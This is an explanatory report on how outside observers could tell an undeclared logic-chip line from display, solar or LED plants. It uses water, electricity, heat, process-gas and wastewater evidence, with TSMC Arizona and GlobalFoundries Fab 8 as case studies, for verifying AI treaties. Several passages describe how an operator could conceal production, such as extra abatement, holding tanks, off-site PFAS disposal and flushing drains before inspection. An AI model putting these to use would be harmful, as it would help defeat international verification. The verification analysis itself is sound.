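# Telling logic chip fabs from display, solar and LED plants by their water, power, gases and waste

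## What the four kinds of plant share, and what an outsider can observe

Factories that make logic chips, flat-panel displays, solar cells and light-emitting diodes (LEDs) work in similar ways. Their machines coat a flat piece of material with thin films, remove parts of those films and wash the piece repeatedly, mostly in clean rooms that run day and night. The plants use a lot of water and electricity, buy corrosive, toxic and flammable gases, and release heat, treated exhaust and chemical wastewater. Logic fabs (fabrication plants) make processor chips on silicon wafers, including the processors that train and run AI models. They can look much like the other three kinds of plant from outside.

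That likeness matters to people who draft international agreements on AI. Most proposed agreements work by controlling hardware, and a regime that counts AI chips fails if somebody makes uncounted ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and judged that nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. They expect this to hold for some years. But dangerous systems may come to need less computing, and a smaller, less sophisticated fab would then be worth hiding. Even then, they argue, investigators would lose track of small data centres before they lost track of fabs, because the fabs would still be larger.

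The argument works for a stand-alone fab but is weaker for a logic line inside a working display, solar or LED plant (a host plant), because the host's ordinary production already explains the building, the power line and the gas deliveries.

### Finding fabs in the treaty proposals

Most of the advice concerns construction and purchases. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, separates three ways to make AI chips in secret: under-reporting the output of declared machines, adding undeclared machines to a declared fab, and running an undeclared fab. Baker would look for an undeclared fab by using satellites and other intelligence to spot construction, monitoring the sales of firms that supply fabs, and sending inspectors to suspect sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate satellites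 and human sources as highly feasible tools against unregistered chip plants, and consider a covert chip supply chain "very difficult" to build. They would also track materials and clean-room parts, though they are unsure whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. All of these tools are less effective against a host plant, because it was built openly years ago and buys silane, solvents and clean-room filters anyway.

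Inspection gives firmer evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inspectors look for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest layers of leading-edge chips and are made only by ASML. Inspectors could then estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines. The EUV test identifies only leading-edge production, however. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that defines advanced chips as those of the 28-nanometre generation and newer, and manufacturers print 28-nanometre chips with older deep-ultraviolet machines.

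The proposals contain almost nothing about water, power, heat and emissions. Wasil and colleagues list "visual and thermal signatures" in their summary as a way to detect chip manufacturing, but in the body of the paper they apply remote sensing and energy monitoring only to data centres. Baker mentions putting instruments on a declared fab's machines or power systems to check production levels. Scher and colleagues would have a common technical body monitor every plant that makes or could make AI chips, and would halt production wherever tracking proves infeasible, but they leave the monitoring methods to a future annex. Their appendix on satellites and power meters deals with data centres, though it raises the possibility of visiting every aluminium smelter to make sure that none has become a secret data centre, which is the host-plant problem in another industry. Baker, Kulp and colleagues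 (2025), also writing about data centres in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to other methods.

The gap is understandable, because an inspector inside the plant could usually tell what kind of plant it is. But getting an inspector inside is difficult. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspect site) requires credible information and then the consensus of an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block a visit to its own territory. The draft also caps such visits at 20 a year in each country.

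Nuclear history is another reason to care about outside evidence. Baker recounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency's older safeguards focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The agency investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four states, and in three of them tips from intelligence services mainly or entirely prompted the inquiry. If chip agreements go the same way, outside evidence will determine which display or solar plants are worth one of the 20 visits.

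### Four steps, four workpieces

The basic cycle is to deposit a film, pattern it, etch it and clean the surface. Deposition usually happens in a vacuum chamber, where a gas such as silane (a compound of silicon and hydrogen) breaks down in heat or in a plasma and leaves a solid layer. The film also coats the chamber walls. Operators clean the walls with a gas such as nitrogen trifluoride (NF3), whose fluorine atoms turn the silicon into a vapour that pumps remove.

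To pattern a film, machines coat it with a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist, expose the photoresist through a mask and dissolve part of it in a developer, usually tetramethylammonium hydroxide (TMAH) in water. Etching then removes the uncovered film with either liquid chemicals or a plasma of fluorine- or chlorine-bearing gas. Cleaning uses acids, ammonia, peroxide and solvents. The plant follows most of these baths with a rinse in ultrapure water, from which it has removed nearly all ions, particles and organic matter.

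Logic fabs repeat this cycle for many dozens of patterned layers on round silicon wafers, 300 mm across in modern plants, so a wafer spends months in the building. Display makers work on glass sheets as large as 3 by 3.4 metres, but a plain liquid-crystal panel needs only about five masks, and finer types perhaps ten or more. Makers of ordinary silicon solar cells don't use photoresist. They roughen thin square wafers in a chemical bath, diffuse a dopant into the surface, deposit a few films and screen-print the metal contacts.

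LED makers grow the light-emitting crystal, commonly gallium nitride on a sapphire wafer, by metal-organic chemical vapour deposition (MOCVD). In this process, metal-organic vapours react with ammonia, or with arsine or phosphine for red and infrared devices. The makers then pattern the device with a few coarse masks.

The outputs below are hypothetical round numbers that show how much the plants differ in scale. The solar row assumes cells that turn 23% of standard sunlight (1,000 watts per square metre) into electricity.

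| Plant | Workpiece | Area of one piece | Masked layers, roughly | Illustrative output | Area per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic fab | 300 mm silicon wafer | 0.071 m² | 70 | 20,000 wafers a month | 47 m² |
| Display plant | 2.94 × 3.37 m glass sheet | 9.9 m² | 5 | 90,000 sheets a month | 30,000 m² |
| Solar cell plant | 182 mm square silicon wafer | 0.033 m² | 0 | 1 gigawatt of cells a year | 12,000 m² |
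| LED plant | 150 mm sapphire wafer | 0.018 m² | 5 | 100,000 wafers a month | 59 m² |

On these figures, the display plant processes about 630 times the area that the logic fab does. If every masked layer is counted as a separate pass, the ratio falls to about 45, because each square metre of logic wafer goes through the cycle fourteen times as often. An LED plant can process the same area as a logic fab and still use quite different chemistry.

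### Water, electricity and gas on their way through a plant

City water first passes through filters, reverse-osmosis membranes and ion-exchange resins until it hardly conducts electricity. The membranes reject a salty fraction, which many plants reuse in cooling towers or scrubbers. After rinsing, the used water leaves through separate drains because fluoride, ammonia, metals and solvents each need different treatment. Operators typically add calcium to the fluoride stream to form solid calcium fluoride, then neutralise the remaining liquid and discharge it to a sewer or river. Recycling reduces intake and discharge without changing output, so two plants that make the same product can take in very different amounts of water. It also tends to concentrate whatever treatment doesn't remove.

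Nearly all the electricity a plant uses becomes heat, because the product stores almost none of it. Process tools, vacuum pumps, chillers and the fans that circulate clean-room air all warm the building. Chilled water collects much of that heat, and cooling towers release it by evaporating water. Removing one megawatt of heat by evaporation alone takes about 36 cubic metres of water a day. Someone who knows a plant's water intake and discharge can therefore roughly estimate its heat output and check that against its power supply.

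The figures will agree for any kind of plant, so their agreement doesn't show which kind it is. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but that it looks like the load of a smelter, fab, paper mill or chemical plant.

Process gas flows from cylinders, tanks or trailers to the tool, then through a vacuum pump and often a small burner or plasma unit beside the tool. Ducts then carry it to the stack through a scrubber, which washes acids, ammonia or dust out of the exhaust air. Destroying or capturing gas along this route is called abatement. Plants use separate ducts for different kinds of contaminated exhaust, partly for safety and partly because acid vapour and ammonia would form a white dust of ammonium salts and clog a shared duct.

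| Exhaust stream | Typical contents | Treatment | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid | Hydrogen fluoride, hydrogen chloride, nitric acid | Scrubber with water and caustic soda | Fluoride, chloride and nitrate in wastewater |
| Ammonia | Ammonia and related alkaline vapours | Scrubber with dilute sulphuric acid | Ammonium sulphate in wastewater |
| Solvent | Isopropyl alcohol, photoresist solvents | Oxidiser, a chamber that burns the vapour, often after an adsorbent wheel has concentrated it | Carbon dioxide, water vapour, some nitrogen oxides |
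| Gases that burn in air | Silane, phosphine, hydrogen, metal-organic vapours | Burner at the tool, then a water wash | Silica and other dusts, acids in the wash water |

The last column matters most to an observer. A scrubber transfers chemical traces from exhaust gas to wastewater, so the wastewater may help identify a plant even when its air emissions are clean.

The fluorinated process gases, such as NF3, CF4, SF6 and c-C4F8, fit none of these streams well. Wet scrubbers remove little CF4 or SF6, because these gases barely dissolve in water and do not react with it. Destroying them requires a very hot flame or a plasma, and they reach the open air intact from tools that have neither. Heat-transfer fluids, which are often fluorinated too, are a separate source of emissions. They hold process tools at a set temperature without entering the process chamber, and slowly evaporate from the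 cooling loops.

### Gas bought and gas emitted

A plant's purchases usually overstate its emissions of the same gas. For one gas the balance is

E = C × (1 − h) × (1 − u) × (1 − a × d)

where E is the mass emitted, C the mass bought, h the share that goes back to the supplier in cylinders, u the share that the tool consumes, a the share of the remaining gas that passes through working abatement, and d the share of that gas which the abatement destroys. New gases also form in the plasma. For one of these, b takes the place of (1 − u), where b is the mass of new gas per kilogram of original gas fed to the tool, and d is the abatement's performance on the new gas.

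In an example with invented values, a plant buys 1,000 kg of c-C4F8 a year and returns 10% in the cylinders, so 900 kg enter the tools. The tools consume 70%, which leaves 270 kg. Abatement treats 90% of that and destroys 95% of what it treats, so about 39 kg reach the air. Each kilogram fed to the tools also yields 50 grams of CF4. Abatement treats 90% of the CF4 too, but destroys only 85% of what it treats, so the plant also emits about 11 kg of CF4, which it may never have bought.

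Emissions are therefore an unreliable guide to production. If the treated share in this example fell from 90% to 45%, perhaps because burners were down for repair, emissions of c-C4F8 would rise to about 155 kg with no change in output. An operator who wanted to hide production could install better abatement to lower emissions. Most of the fluorine kept out of the stack would then end up as fluoride in wastewater or in calcium fluoride sludge, so a full fluorine balance would need data on stack emissions, wastewater and sludge.

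### Volume, intensity and composition

Two plants can be compared by their total consumption, their consumption per square metre of product, or the mix of substances in their exhaust, and each comparison can give a different answer. A large display plant may take in more water and NF3 in total than a logic fab, but far less per square metre of product. Its exhaust may also contain a different mix of substances, whatever the quantities.

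Volume per square metre is the fairest way to compare two processes. It is also the hardest measure for an outsider to get, because it requires the area processed, which an operator with an undeclared line has a motive to misstate. Total volumes don't require the area, but they mostly reflect the size of the plant, so they are poor at revealing a logic line inside a larger host plant. If the host discharges 10,000 cubic metres of wastewater a day and that figure varies by 10% with the product mix, the 500 cubic metres added by a logic line would fall within the normal variation.

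Measuring composition can avoid this problem when there is a marker, a substance that one kind of plant uses and the others use little or not at all. The background level of a marker is close to zero, so the logic line's contribution only has to exceed the detection limit after dilution, whereas for a shared substance it has to exceed the host's normal variation. One kilogram of a marker a day in the same wastewater gives roughly 100 micrograms per litre, which laboratories can measure for many substances.

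Ratios between two shared substances work in a similar way but are weaker evidence. They don't depend on the size of the plant or, for gases in one plume, on how much the wind has diluted them. But abatement destroys some gases more completely than others, which shifts the ratio, and emissions from a large host plant make the mixture look more like that plant's own. Markers can fail too, because an operator who knows which substance reveals the line can capture it or look for a substitute.

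### Four levels of access

Nuclear arms control specialists have long asked how much they can learn about a site without entering it. According to Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), experts often consider satellite imagery, wide-area environmental monitoring, standoff detection and perimeter surveillance the most promising techniques for verifying disarmament from outside. For chip plants, the practical levels of observation are satellite imagery, samples taken at the fence line or downstream, utility and regulatory records, and inspection.

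Satellites can, without anyone's consent, observe construction, cooling equipment, substations, storage tanks and warm roofs. Baker adds that a roof where snow does not build up is also a sign of heat. Analysts looking for data centres can check for cooling equipment that is large relative to the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a 10-megawatt data centre as an array of cooling towers beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A logic line in a host plant would produce no such mismatch, because a large cooling plant is normal for a building that size.

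Even for new chip plants, satellite images have worked best when combined with other evidence. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* summarizes a *Financial Times* investigation of three factories in the Guanlan district of Shenzhen. The images showed fast construction in one distinctive style, but the link to Huawei came from people familiar with the matter and from reporters' visits near the sites.

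An outsider can also sample air downwind of the stacks, or water from the river or sewage works that receives the discharge, and test it for particular molecules. This requires entry to the country but not to the plant. Other factories may share the same air and sewer, so detecting a substance does not by itself show which building released it.

Records include electricity and water bills, air and discharge permits, and emissions reports. Koopmanschap and Barten classify power monitoring as dependent on the utility's cooperation. Records are the cheapest level of observation in countries whose agencies publish permits and emissions data. Elsewhere, a government can withhold or falsify them.

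An accurate meter is better evidence than a permit, because it records the use of every tool on its line, including undeclared ones, while a permit lists only what the operator chose to apply for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared satellite images of two data centres, in Ajman and Memphis, with the commercial announcements. It found inconsistencies and concluded that official timelines, permits and company publications are not enough on their own.

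Inspectors can count lithography machines, read the labels on gas cabinets and sample the waste from a single drain before it mixes with the rest. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the host country has 24 hours to let them in. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A day is long enough to stop a line and flush its drains, but far too short to remove the machines.

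## Water, power and heat at a leading-edge logic fab: TSMC Arizona

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract maker of logic chips, is building three fabs on 1,129 acres of desert in Phoenix. In 2024 it was negotiating for up to $6.6 billion from the US government to buy machines for them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the subsidy programme, therefore had to estimate the plant's effects on local air and water. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024) gives daily figures for water, discharge, electricity and gas at each fab in full production. Few governments publish such figures for a leading-edge plant.

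The figures are NIST's forecasts, based on what an existing fab in Tainan uses, because TSMC is copying that fab as closely as the site and local rules allow. For the third fab, NIST had only preliminary data because the machines were still in development. The last four rows of the table below are calculated from NIST's daily totals, using the rule that one megawatt of heat evaporates about 36 cubic metres of water a day.

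| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned chip generation | 4 and 5 nm | 2 and 3 nm | 2 nm or newer |
| City water, million gallons a day | 4.75 | 5.70 | 6.84 |
| Discharge, million gallons a day | 3.80 | 4.56 | 5.47 |
| Water taken in but not discharged | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Heat removed if all of that evaporates | 100 MW | 120 MW | 144 MW |
| Average electrical load (2.85 GWh a day) | 119 MW | 119 MW | 119 MW |
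| Average heat from natural gas (14,160 therms a day) | 17 MW | 17 MW | 17 MW |

Phase 1 takes 4.75 million gallons, or about 18,000 cubic metres. The figure can look like 4.755 because it is followed by a footnote number, 5. The three phases add up exactly to the printed total of 17.29 million gallons only if phase 1 takes 4.75 million.

The numbers are also too regular to be meter readings from three fabs. Each phase takes in 20% more water than the one before it and discharges 80% of its intake, while all three use the same amount of electricity. TSMC probably scaled up one estimate and applied an assumed discharge ratio.

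Five days after NIST published the draft, TSMC raised the total by 18%, from 14.624 to 17.29 million gallons a day. NIST also describes a scenario without the subsidy, in which phase 1 has only enough machines for 50 to 70% of its capacity but still takes 4.02 million gallons a day. That figure is poor evidence that water use hardly falls when output does, because it may predate the revision. The old total also implies 4.02 million gallons a day for a fully equipped phase 1, if the same 20% steps applied then.

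NIST seems never to have finished the assessment. Its web page *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*, updated on 28 September 2026, lists no final version for TSMC and describes a later law that exempts some subsidised chip projects from review. According to Sierra Club's *Community and Labor Groups React to CHIPS Act Contract with TSMC* (2024), the government instead wrote measures from the draft into its contract with TSMC, and the company agreed to publish progress reports on its environmental compliance. The revised draft therefore remains the most detailed official forecast.

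An outsider who could read the city's water supply agreements with TSMC would also learn of planned expansion years before a new fab drew any water. Phoenix has promised the company up to 11.4 million gallons a day, enough for the first two phases but not for all three, so TSMC will need a new or amended agreement before phase 3 can run at full output.

### Use since production began

Chip production started in late 2024. Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* (2025) gives the company's own figure for the first fab, about 4.75 million gallons of water a day, 65% of it recycled. This exactly matches the 2024 forecast for full production, even though the fab had been running for less than a year, so TSMC may well have repeated the forecast instead of measuring actual use.

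It is also unclear what total the 65% applies to. If the fab uses 4.75 million gallons a day in all, only about 1.7 million come from the city. If the 4.75 million is the city supply, as in NIST's table, and makes up the other 35%, the fab uses about 13.6 million gallons a day in all.

Company reporting narrows this down only a little. TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* gives the combined tap water use of six subsidiaries, including TSMC Arizona. That total rose from 8.5 million cubic metres in 2023 to 18.2 million in 2025. Steady use of 4.75 million gallons a day would come to 6.6 million cubic metres a year, and 1.7 million gallons a day to 2.3 million. Either fits within the increase of 9.7 million, because a new fab in Japan started up over the same period and could account for the rest.

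TSMC also reports that its newest sites, seven fab phases and packaging plants including phase 1 in Arizona, used about a fifth of all its tap water in 2025. Many were still qualifying their processes. The seven averaged roughly 10,000 cubic metres (2.6 million gallons) a day each, so if the city does supply Arizona with 4.75 million gallons a day, Arizona is well above that average.

### Water and electricity per wafer

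Calculating use per wafer requires the fab's output. The usual estimate for the first fab is about 20,000 wafer starts a month, but NIST's resource table contains no capacity figure to confirm it. At that rate, 18,000 cubic metres of water a day is 27 cubic metres per wafer, and 2.85 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day is about 4,300 kilowatt-hours per wafer. If the fab can start 30,000 wafers a month, both results fall by a third.

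TSMC reports its averages in a different unit, the wafer mask layer, which is one patterned layer on one 300 mm wafer or on the same area of smaller wafers. In 2025 the whole company averaged 153.3 litres of tap water and 34.7 kilowatt-hours per layer. At those rates, a wafer with 70 layers would need about 11 cubic metres of water and 2,400 kilowatt-hours.

Dividing the company's total use by its total output gives an even lower figure, because that output includes many older chips with fewer layers. TSMC's *Sustainability Accounting Standards Board Index* puts production at about 15 to 17 million wafers a year.

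| Basis | Tap water per wafer | Electricity per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona phase 1 forecast, 20,000 wafers a month | 27 m³ | 4,300 kWh |
| Arizona phase 1 forecast, 30,000 wafers a month | 18 m³ | 2,900 kWh |
| TSMC average per layer in 2025, times 70 layers | 11 m³ | 2,400 kWh |
| TSMC total use in 2025, divided by 15 to 17 million wafers | 7.5 to 8.5 m³ | 1,700 to 1,900 kWh |

Arizona's forecast water use is about 2.5 times the company average for a 70-layer wafer, and its forecast electricity use is about 1.8 times the average. Differences in recycling could explain the whole water gap. TSMC's average recycling rate for process water was 85–91% every year from 2021 to 2025, compared with 65% in Arizona. If the rates are comparable, Arizona must buy 35 litres of water for every 100 it uses, while the average TSMC fab must buy only 9 to 15.

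The electricity gap needs another explanation. Phase 1 may be larger than 20,000 wafers a month, the forecast may be deliberately high, or a 5-nanometre layer may take more electricity than an average one. Experience also reduces the electricity needed per layer. TSMC got 50% more layers from each kilowatt-hour in the second year of 3-nanometre production than in the first.

Water use is a poor guide to output. The phase 1 supply could support 20,000 wafers a month at Arizona's rate of water use per wafer, or nearly 70,000 at the company-wide average. Electricity use is a somewhat better guide, giving a range of about 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month.

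On the same figures, a small undeclared line starting 1,000 leading-edge wafers a month would take roughly 350 to 900 cubic metres of water a day and draw 3 to 6 megawatts. The real figures could well be higher, because clean-room fans and water treatment have to run however few wafers are in the building. TSMC's newest sites, for example, must have been drawing water while producing almost nothing, because leaving them out lowers the company's average water use per layer by 20%, about the same as their share of the water.

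### Checking the heat against the power

Phase 1 takes in 0.95 million gallons (3,600 cubic metres) more water a day than it discharges. If all of this evaporates, it carries off about 100 megawatts of heat. The electrical load is 119 megawatts and burning gas adds 17, so evaporation would remove roughly three-quarters of the energy that enters the plant. The rest could leave in warm exhaust air and wastewater. Wastewater 10°C warmer than the incoming water would carry about 7 megawatts.

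Much of this agreement may be luck. The 0.95 million gallons is the 20% left over from the apparent 80% discharge ratio. The weakness shows in Phase 3, where the unreturned water would remove 144 megawatts of heat, more than the 136 megawatts that electricity and gas supply. TSMC raised the water forecast for each phase without raising the power forecast to match.

Reported use is a better test. In 2025 TSMC's subsidiaries took in 18.2 million cubic metres of tap water and discharged 15.0 million. Evaporating the difference would remove about 240 megawatts of heat. Their electrical load was roughly 340 megawatts, estimated from the company's total consumption and the share it reports for Taiwan. Evaporation would therefore remove about 70% of that load, which is lower than the 84% forecast for phase 1 but close enough to suggest that the method works on real plants.

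The estimate can be wrong if the observer misses a source of water. TSMC's Taiwan fabs bought 108.9 million cubic metres of tap water in 2025 and discharged 82.7 million. If the difference all evaporated, it provided about 2,000 megawatts of cooling. But the fabs also took in 22.7 million cubic metres of treated sewage and other reclaimed water. Adding that raises the estimate to about 3,700 megawatts, well above their electrical load of about 2,900, so some of the water must have left in ways that the discharge figure doesn't cover.

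Small meter errors also matter, because the method subtracts one large flow from another. If the discharge meter at phase 1 read 5% low, the heat estimate would rise by 20 megawatts. Solar panels on the site would cause a smaller error. TSMC has covered the Arizona car park with 14.6 megawatts of panels, but the company's own generation across all its sites averaged less than 3 megawatts in 2025.

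### What recycling hides

Fabs recycle water, so their city supply can be much smaller than the flow of ultrapure water through their tools. In 2025 TSMC recycled 319 million cubic metres of water company-wide and bought 127 million cubic metres of tap water, so city meters recorded well under half of the water in use.

TSMC's water recycling in Arizona is still fairly simple. According to *Managing Arizona’s most precious resource*, the recycled water goes to the central chillers and air scrubbers, where it doesn't have to be ultrapure. Each litre reused this way frees a litre of city water for the ultrapure system. In Taiwan, TSMC also uses reclaimed water in advanced chip production. It finds that this water contains less organic carbon than tap water and cuts the chemicals needed for purification by more than 20%.

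TSMC began building a much larger reclamation plant in Phoenix in 2025. Its wastewater permit requires the plant to be running by June 2028. Bacteria will break down organic waste in tanks with and without air, softeners and ion-exchange resins will remove minerals, and brine concentrators will recover much of the remaining water from the salt. NIST gives the recovery rate as at least 90% in one place and at least 95% in another. The table shows how each rate would change the visible flows if evaporation stays the same.

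| Share of wastewater recovered | City water, phase 1 | Discharge, phase 1 | City water, all phases | Discharge, all phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plant opens | 4.75 | 3.80 | 17.29 | 13.83 |
| 90% | 1.33 | 0.38 | 4.84 | 1.38 |
| 95% | 1.14 | 0.19 | 4.15 | 0.69 |

All flows are in millions of gallons a day. At 95% recovery, three fabs would take less city water than was planned for the first alone. An observer watching only the supply meter could see water use fall while the production area more than tripled and the site moved to newer chips.

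The heat check would still work, however, because recycling cuts intake and discharge by the same amount. The difference between them remains 0.95 million gallons a day for phase 1. To reduce it, the operator would have to cool the plant with dry radiators, which need large banks of fans and work poorly in desert summers. Recycling also makes the estimate more accurate, since a 5% error in a very small discharge barely affects the result.

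The newest fabs will probably leave less wastewater to sample in the sewer because they recycle more of it. At 95% recovery, the sewer would receive a twentieth of the former volume, and the brine concentrators would leave much of the dissolved material as salt or sludge, which trucks would probably remove.

### Separate drains for separate chemicals

The existing treatment building in Phoenix has a line for each main kind of waste. One neutralises acids, another treats TMAH (the photoresist developer), and others treat ammonia and fluoride. A further line recovers sulphuric acid for reuse on site. Other equipment cleans rinse water from the tools, and a final unit thickens and dries the sludge.

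Few of these lines would identify a logic fab on their own. Display plants also use TMAH, solar plants produce a lot of fluoride, and LED plants handle large amounts of ammonia. Finding all of the lines in one building is stronger evidence, but a big display plant could have nearly all of them.

TSMC's more specific company-wide list divides its fabs' wastewater into 39 streams, several of which contain copper or cobalt from plating and polishing the metal wires inside the chip. Solar cells and LEDs don't need this kind of wiring. Some displays have copper lines, but cobalt would be hard to explain at a display, solar or LED plant. TSMC casts the recovered metals into bars and sells them, along with ammonium sulphate, TMAH and fluorine compounds. Shipping records for these by-products could help an investigator who can't sample the wastewater.

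Two features of the Phoenix site would make sampling harder. Holding tanks just before the sewer connection let the operator test the wastewater, store it briefly and send it back for more treatment, so the operator could keep a batch that would reveal an undeclared process out of the public sewer. TSMC also plans to keep the waste it knows to contain PFAS (long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, some of them used in photoresist) in closed storage and send it to an outside disposal firm, so a likely marker of chipmaking would leave by road. Sierra Club and its partners complain that TSMC has not explained how that firm will destroy the waste.

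### What the air permit allows

Phases 1 and 2 share an air permit from Maricopa County that limits their total emissions over any 12 months. The limits are 90 tons each for organic vapours, nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide, and 63 tons for particles. Any single hazardous air pollutant, such as hydrogen fluoride, hydrogen chloride or arsine, is limited to 9 tons, and all of them together to 22.5 tons. TSMC uses oxidisers and scrubbers to stay within the limits. The permit does not cover the fluorinated gases, though TSMC has promised to destroy at least 90% of them.

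These limits contain almost no information about chipmaking. Each is 90% of a threshold in the county's rules. The thresholds are 100 tons for organic vapours, 70 for particles, 10 for a single hazardous pollutant and 25 for all hazardous pollutants together. A factory above a threshold counts as a major source and needs a stricter permit, so TSMC evidently asked for limits just below the thresholds, which a furniture plant could also do. The limits also cover emissions from boilers, cooling towers and emergency engines, which any large factory may have.

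The list of pollutants is more useful than the quantities. Arsine is rare outside semiconductor work, though some LED makers use it in far larger amounts. A change of permit can also be a clue. NIST expects phase 3 to emit about as much as the first two phases together, which would make the whole site a major source and open its new permit to public comment.

### Power and hydrogen for EUV machines

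Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines are the most distinctive electrical load in a leading-edge fab. In each machine, a powerful laser turns tens of thousands of tin droplets a second into plasma, which gives off the EUV light. Very little of the laser's energy reaches the wafer as usable light, and cooling water removes almost all the rest. Industry estimates commonly put the power draw of one machine, including its laser and pumps, at somewhat more than 1 megawatt, several times that of an older deep-ultraviolet machine.

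EUV machines use a modest share of the fab's electricity. Suppose a fab starts 20,000 wafers a month, prints 14 layers of each with EUV, and gets 1,500 exposures a day from each machine. It would need about seven machines, which at 1.2 megawatts each would draw 8.4 megawatts, or 7% of the load forecast for phase 1. Most of the electricity goes to equipment that display, solar and LED plants also have, so a utility that knew only the total load could not tell whether the fab had EUV machines.

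The load pattern of EUV machines isn't much help in identifying a logic fab either, and TSMC is making it smoother. In 2025 the company introduced a programme that cut the machines' peak power by 44% without reducing output. It cut their annual energy use by much less, up to 8%, which suggests that they spend only a small part of their time near the peak.

Hydrogen is the other unusual input. Air absorbs EUV light, so the machine works in a near-vacuum with a little hydrogen flowing through it. The hydrogen reacts with tin on the mirrors to form stannane, a gas that the pumps can remove. If each machine used 500 standard litres a minute, a plausible round figure, seven would need about 5,000 cubic metres (450 kilograms) a day, or one to two trailers of compressed gas.

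Hydrogen deliveries on that scale would be visible at the gate of a display or solar plant that had little other need for the gas. An LED plant could hide them more easily, because its MOCVD reactors use hydrogen as a carrier gas. A fab making 28-nanometre chips needs no EUV machines, so it would have neither the extra hydrogen deliveries nor the extra load.

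## Process gases at a logic fab: GlobalFoundries' 2024 emissions filing

TSMC's air permit in Arizona leaves out the fluorinated process gases, but a federal programme covers them. Large US plants calculate their greenhouse-gas emissions each year and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, has published its 2024 report for Fab 8, a logic fab in Malta, New York. The report lists how many tonnes of each gas the fab released and, for many gases, which process step released them.

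Fab 8's most advanced chips belong to the 12- and 14-nanometre generations, which manufacturers print without EUV machines, so the plant is not leading-edge. It would still count as an advanced fab under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which sets the threshold at 28 nanometres.

The company also reports that it processed 22,234 square metres of silicon in 2024. That is 93% of stated capacity, or about 315,000 wafers at 26,000 a month. Its boilers, solvent oxidisers and abatement units burned natural gas at an average rate of about 15 megawatts, close to the 17 megawatts that NIST forecast for each phase in Arizona.

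| Gas | Tonnes released | Grams per m² of silicon | Main use or origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2O | 56.8 | 2,560 | Supplies oxygen when silane forms silicon dioxide films |
| CF4 | 9.09 | 409 | Etches oxide and nitride; also forms during cleaning and etching |
| NF3 | 0.34 | 15 | Cleans deposition chambers; also etches |
| C2F6 | 0.082 | 3.7 | Probably a by-product of etching |
| CHF3 | 0.077 | 3.5 | Etches oxide |
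| CH3F | 0.020 | 0.92 | Etches nitride while sparing oxide and silicon |
| c-C4F8 | 0.011 | 0.50 | Etches deep, narrow holes in oxide |
| SF6 | 0.005 | 0.22 | Etches silicon and tungsten |
| CH2F2 | 0.004 | 0.17 | Etches nitride and oxide |
| C4F6 | 0.003 | 0.13 | Etches the narrowest holes in oxide |

N2O and CF4 make up 99% of the mass. Display plants also release both, so neither gas would identify a logic fab. The gases at the bottom of the table are more specific to chipmaking. Carbon-rich gases such as c-C4F8 and C4F6 break down in the plasma and coat the side walls of a hole with a thin polymer, so the etcher cuts downward without widening the hole. Chipmakers need to etch this way to make the contacts between transistors and wiring.

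The factors that EPA uses to decide which plants must report are far too high for Fab 8's C2F6 and SF6 emissions. J. J. Keller's *Table I-1 to Subpart I of Part 98* (2024) lists them as 1,000 grams of C2F6 and 200 grams of SF6 per square metre of chips. Fab 8 reported 3.7 grams and 0.2 grams. The factors don't account for abatement, and they date from a time when many fabs cleaned their chambers with C2F6 instead of NF3.

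### Why CF4 exceeds NF3

Fab 8 reported emitting 27 times as much CF4 as NF3, although it uses NF3 to clean its deposition chambers. GlobalFoundries attributes most of the CF4, 6.4 tonnes, to this remote plasma cleaning and 2.7 tonnes to etching. During cleaning, a unit outside the chamber splits the NF3 and feeds in the fluorine. Very little NF3 remains, but some of the fluorine reacts with carbon in the films or residues to form CF4.

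J. J. Keller's *Table I–12 to Subpart I of Part 98* (2024) lists EPA's revised factors, which first apply to reports for 2025. For each kilogram of NF3 fed to a remote cleaning unit, 18 grams remain unreacted and 37 grams of CF4 form. If the earlier factors were similar, Fab 8 fed about 173 tonnes of NF3 to its remote cleaning units in 2024, and about 3.1 tonnes would have come through unreacted. GlobalFoundries reported only 0.17 tonnes from this step, so it must have assumed that abatement destroyed about 94% of the unreacted gas.

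The company lists 150 abatement units for NF3 from remote cleaning and none for the CF4 that forms in the same chambers, so the ratio of CF4 to NF3 from this step rises from about 2 to 1 before abatement to 37 to 1 after it. The true CF4 release could be lower if the units destroy some CF4 without the company claiming credit, or higher because fluorine can form new CF4 in a burner that runs on natural gas.

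An observer would learn far more from NF3 deliveries than from emissions. By this estimate, the plant used more than three tonnes of NF3 a week, about 500 times as much as it released. The year's supply contained about 139 tonnes of fluorine.

### Calculated, not measured

GlobalFoundries calculated its process-gas releases from gas consumption rather than measuring them at the stack. It divided the amount of each gas consumed among process steps, using counts of wafers and chamber cleans, then applied EPA's default values for unreacted gas, by-products and abatement. It claimed no abatement of N2O.

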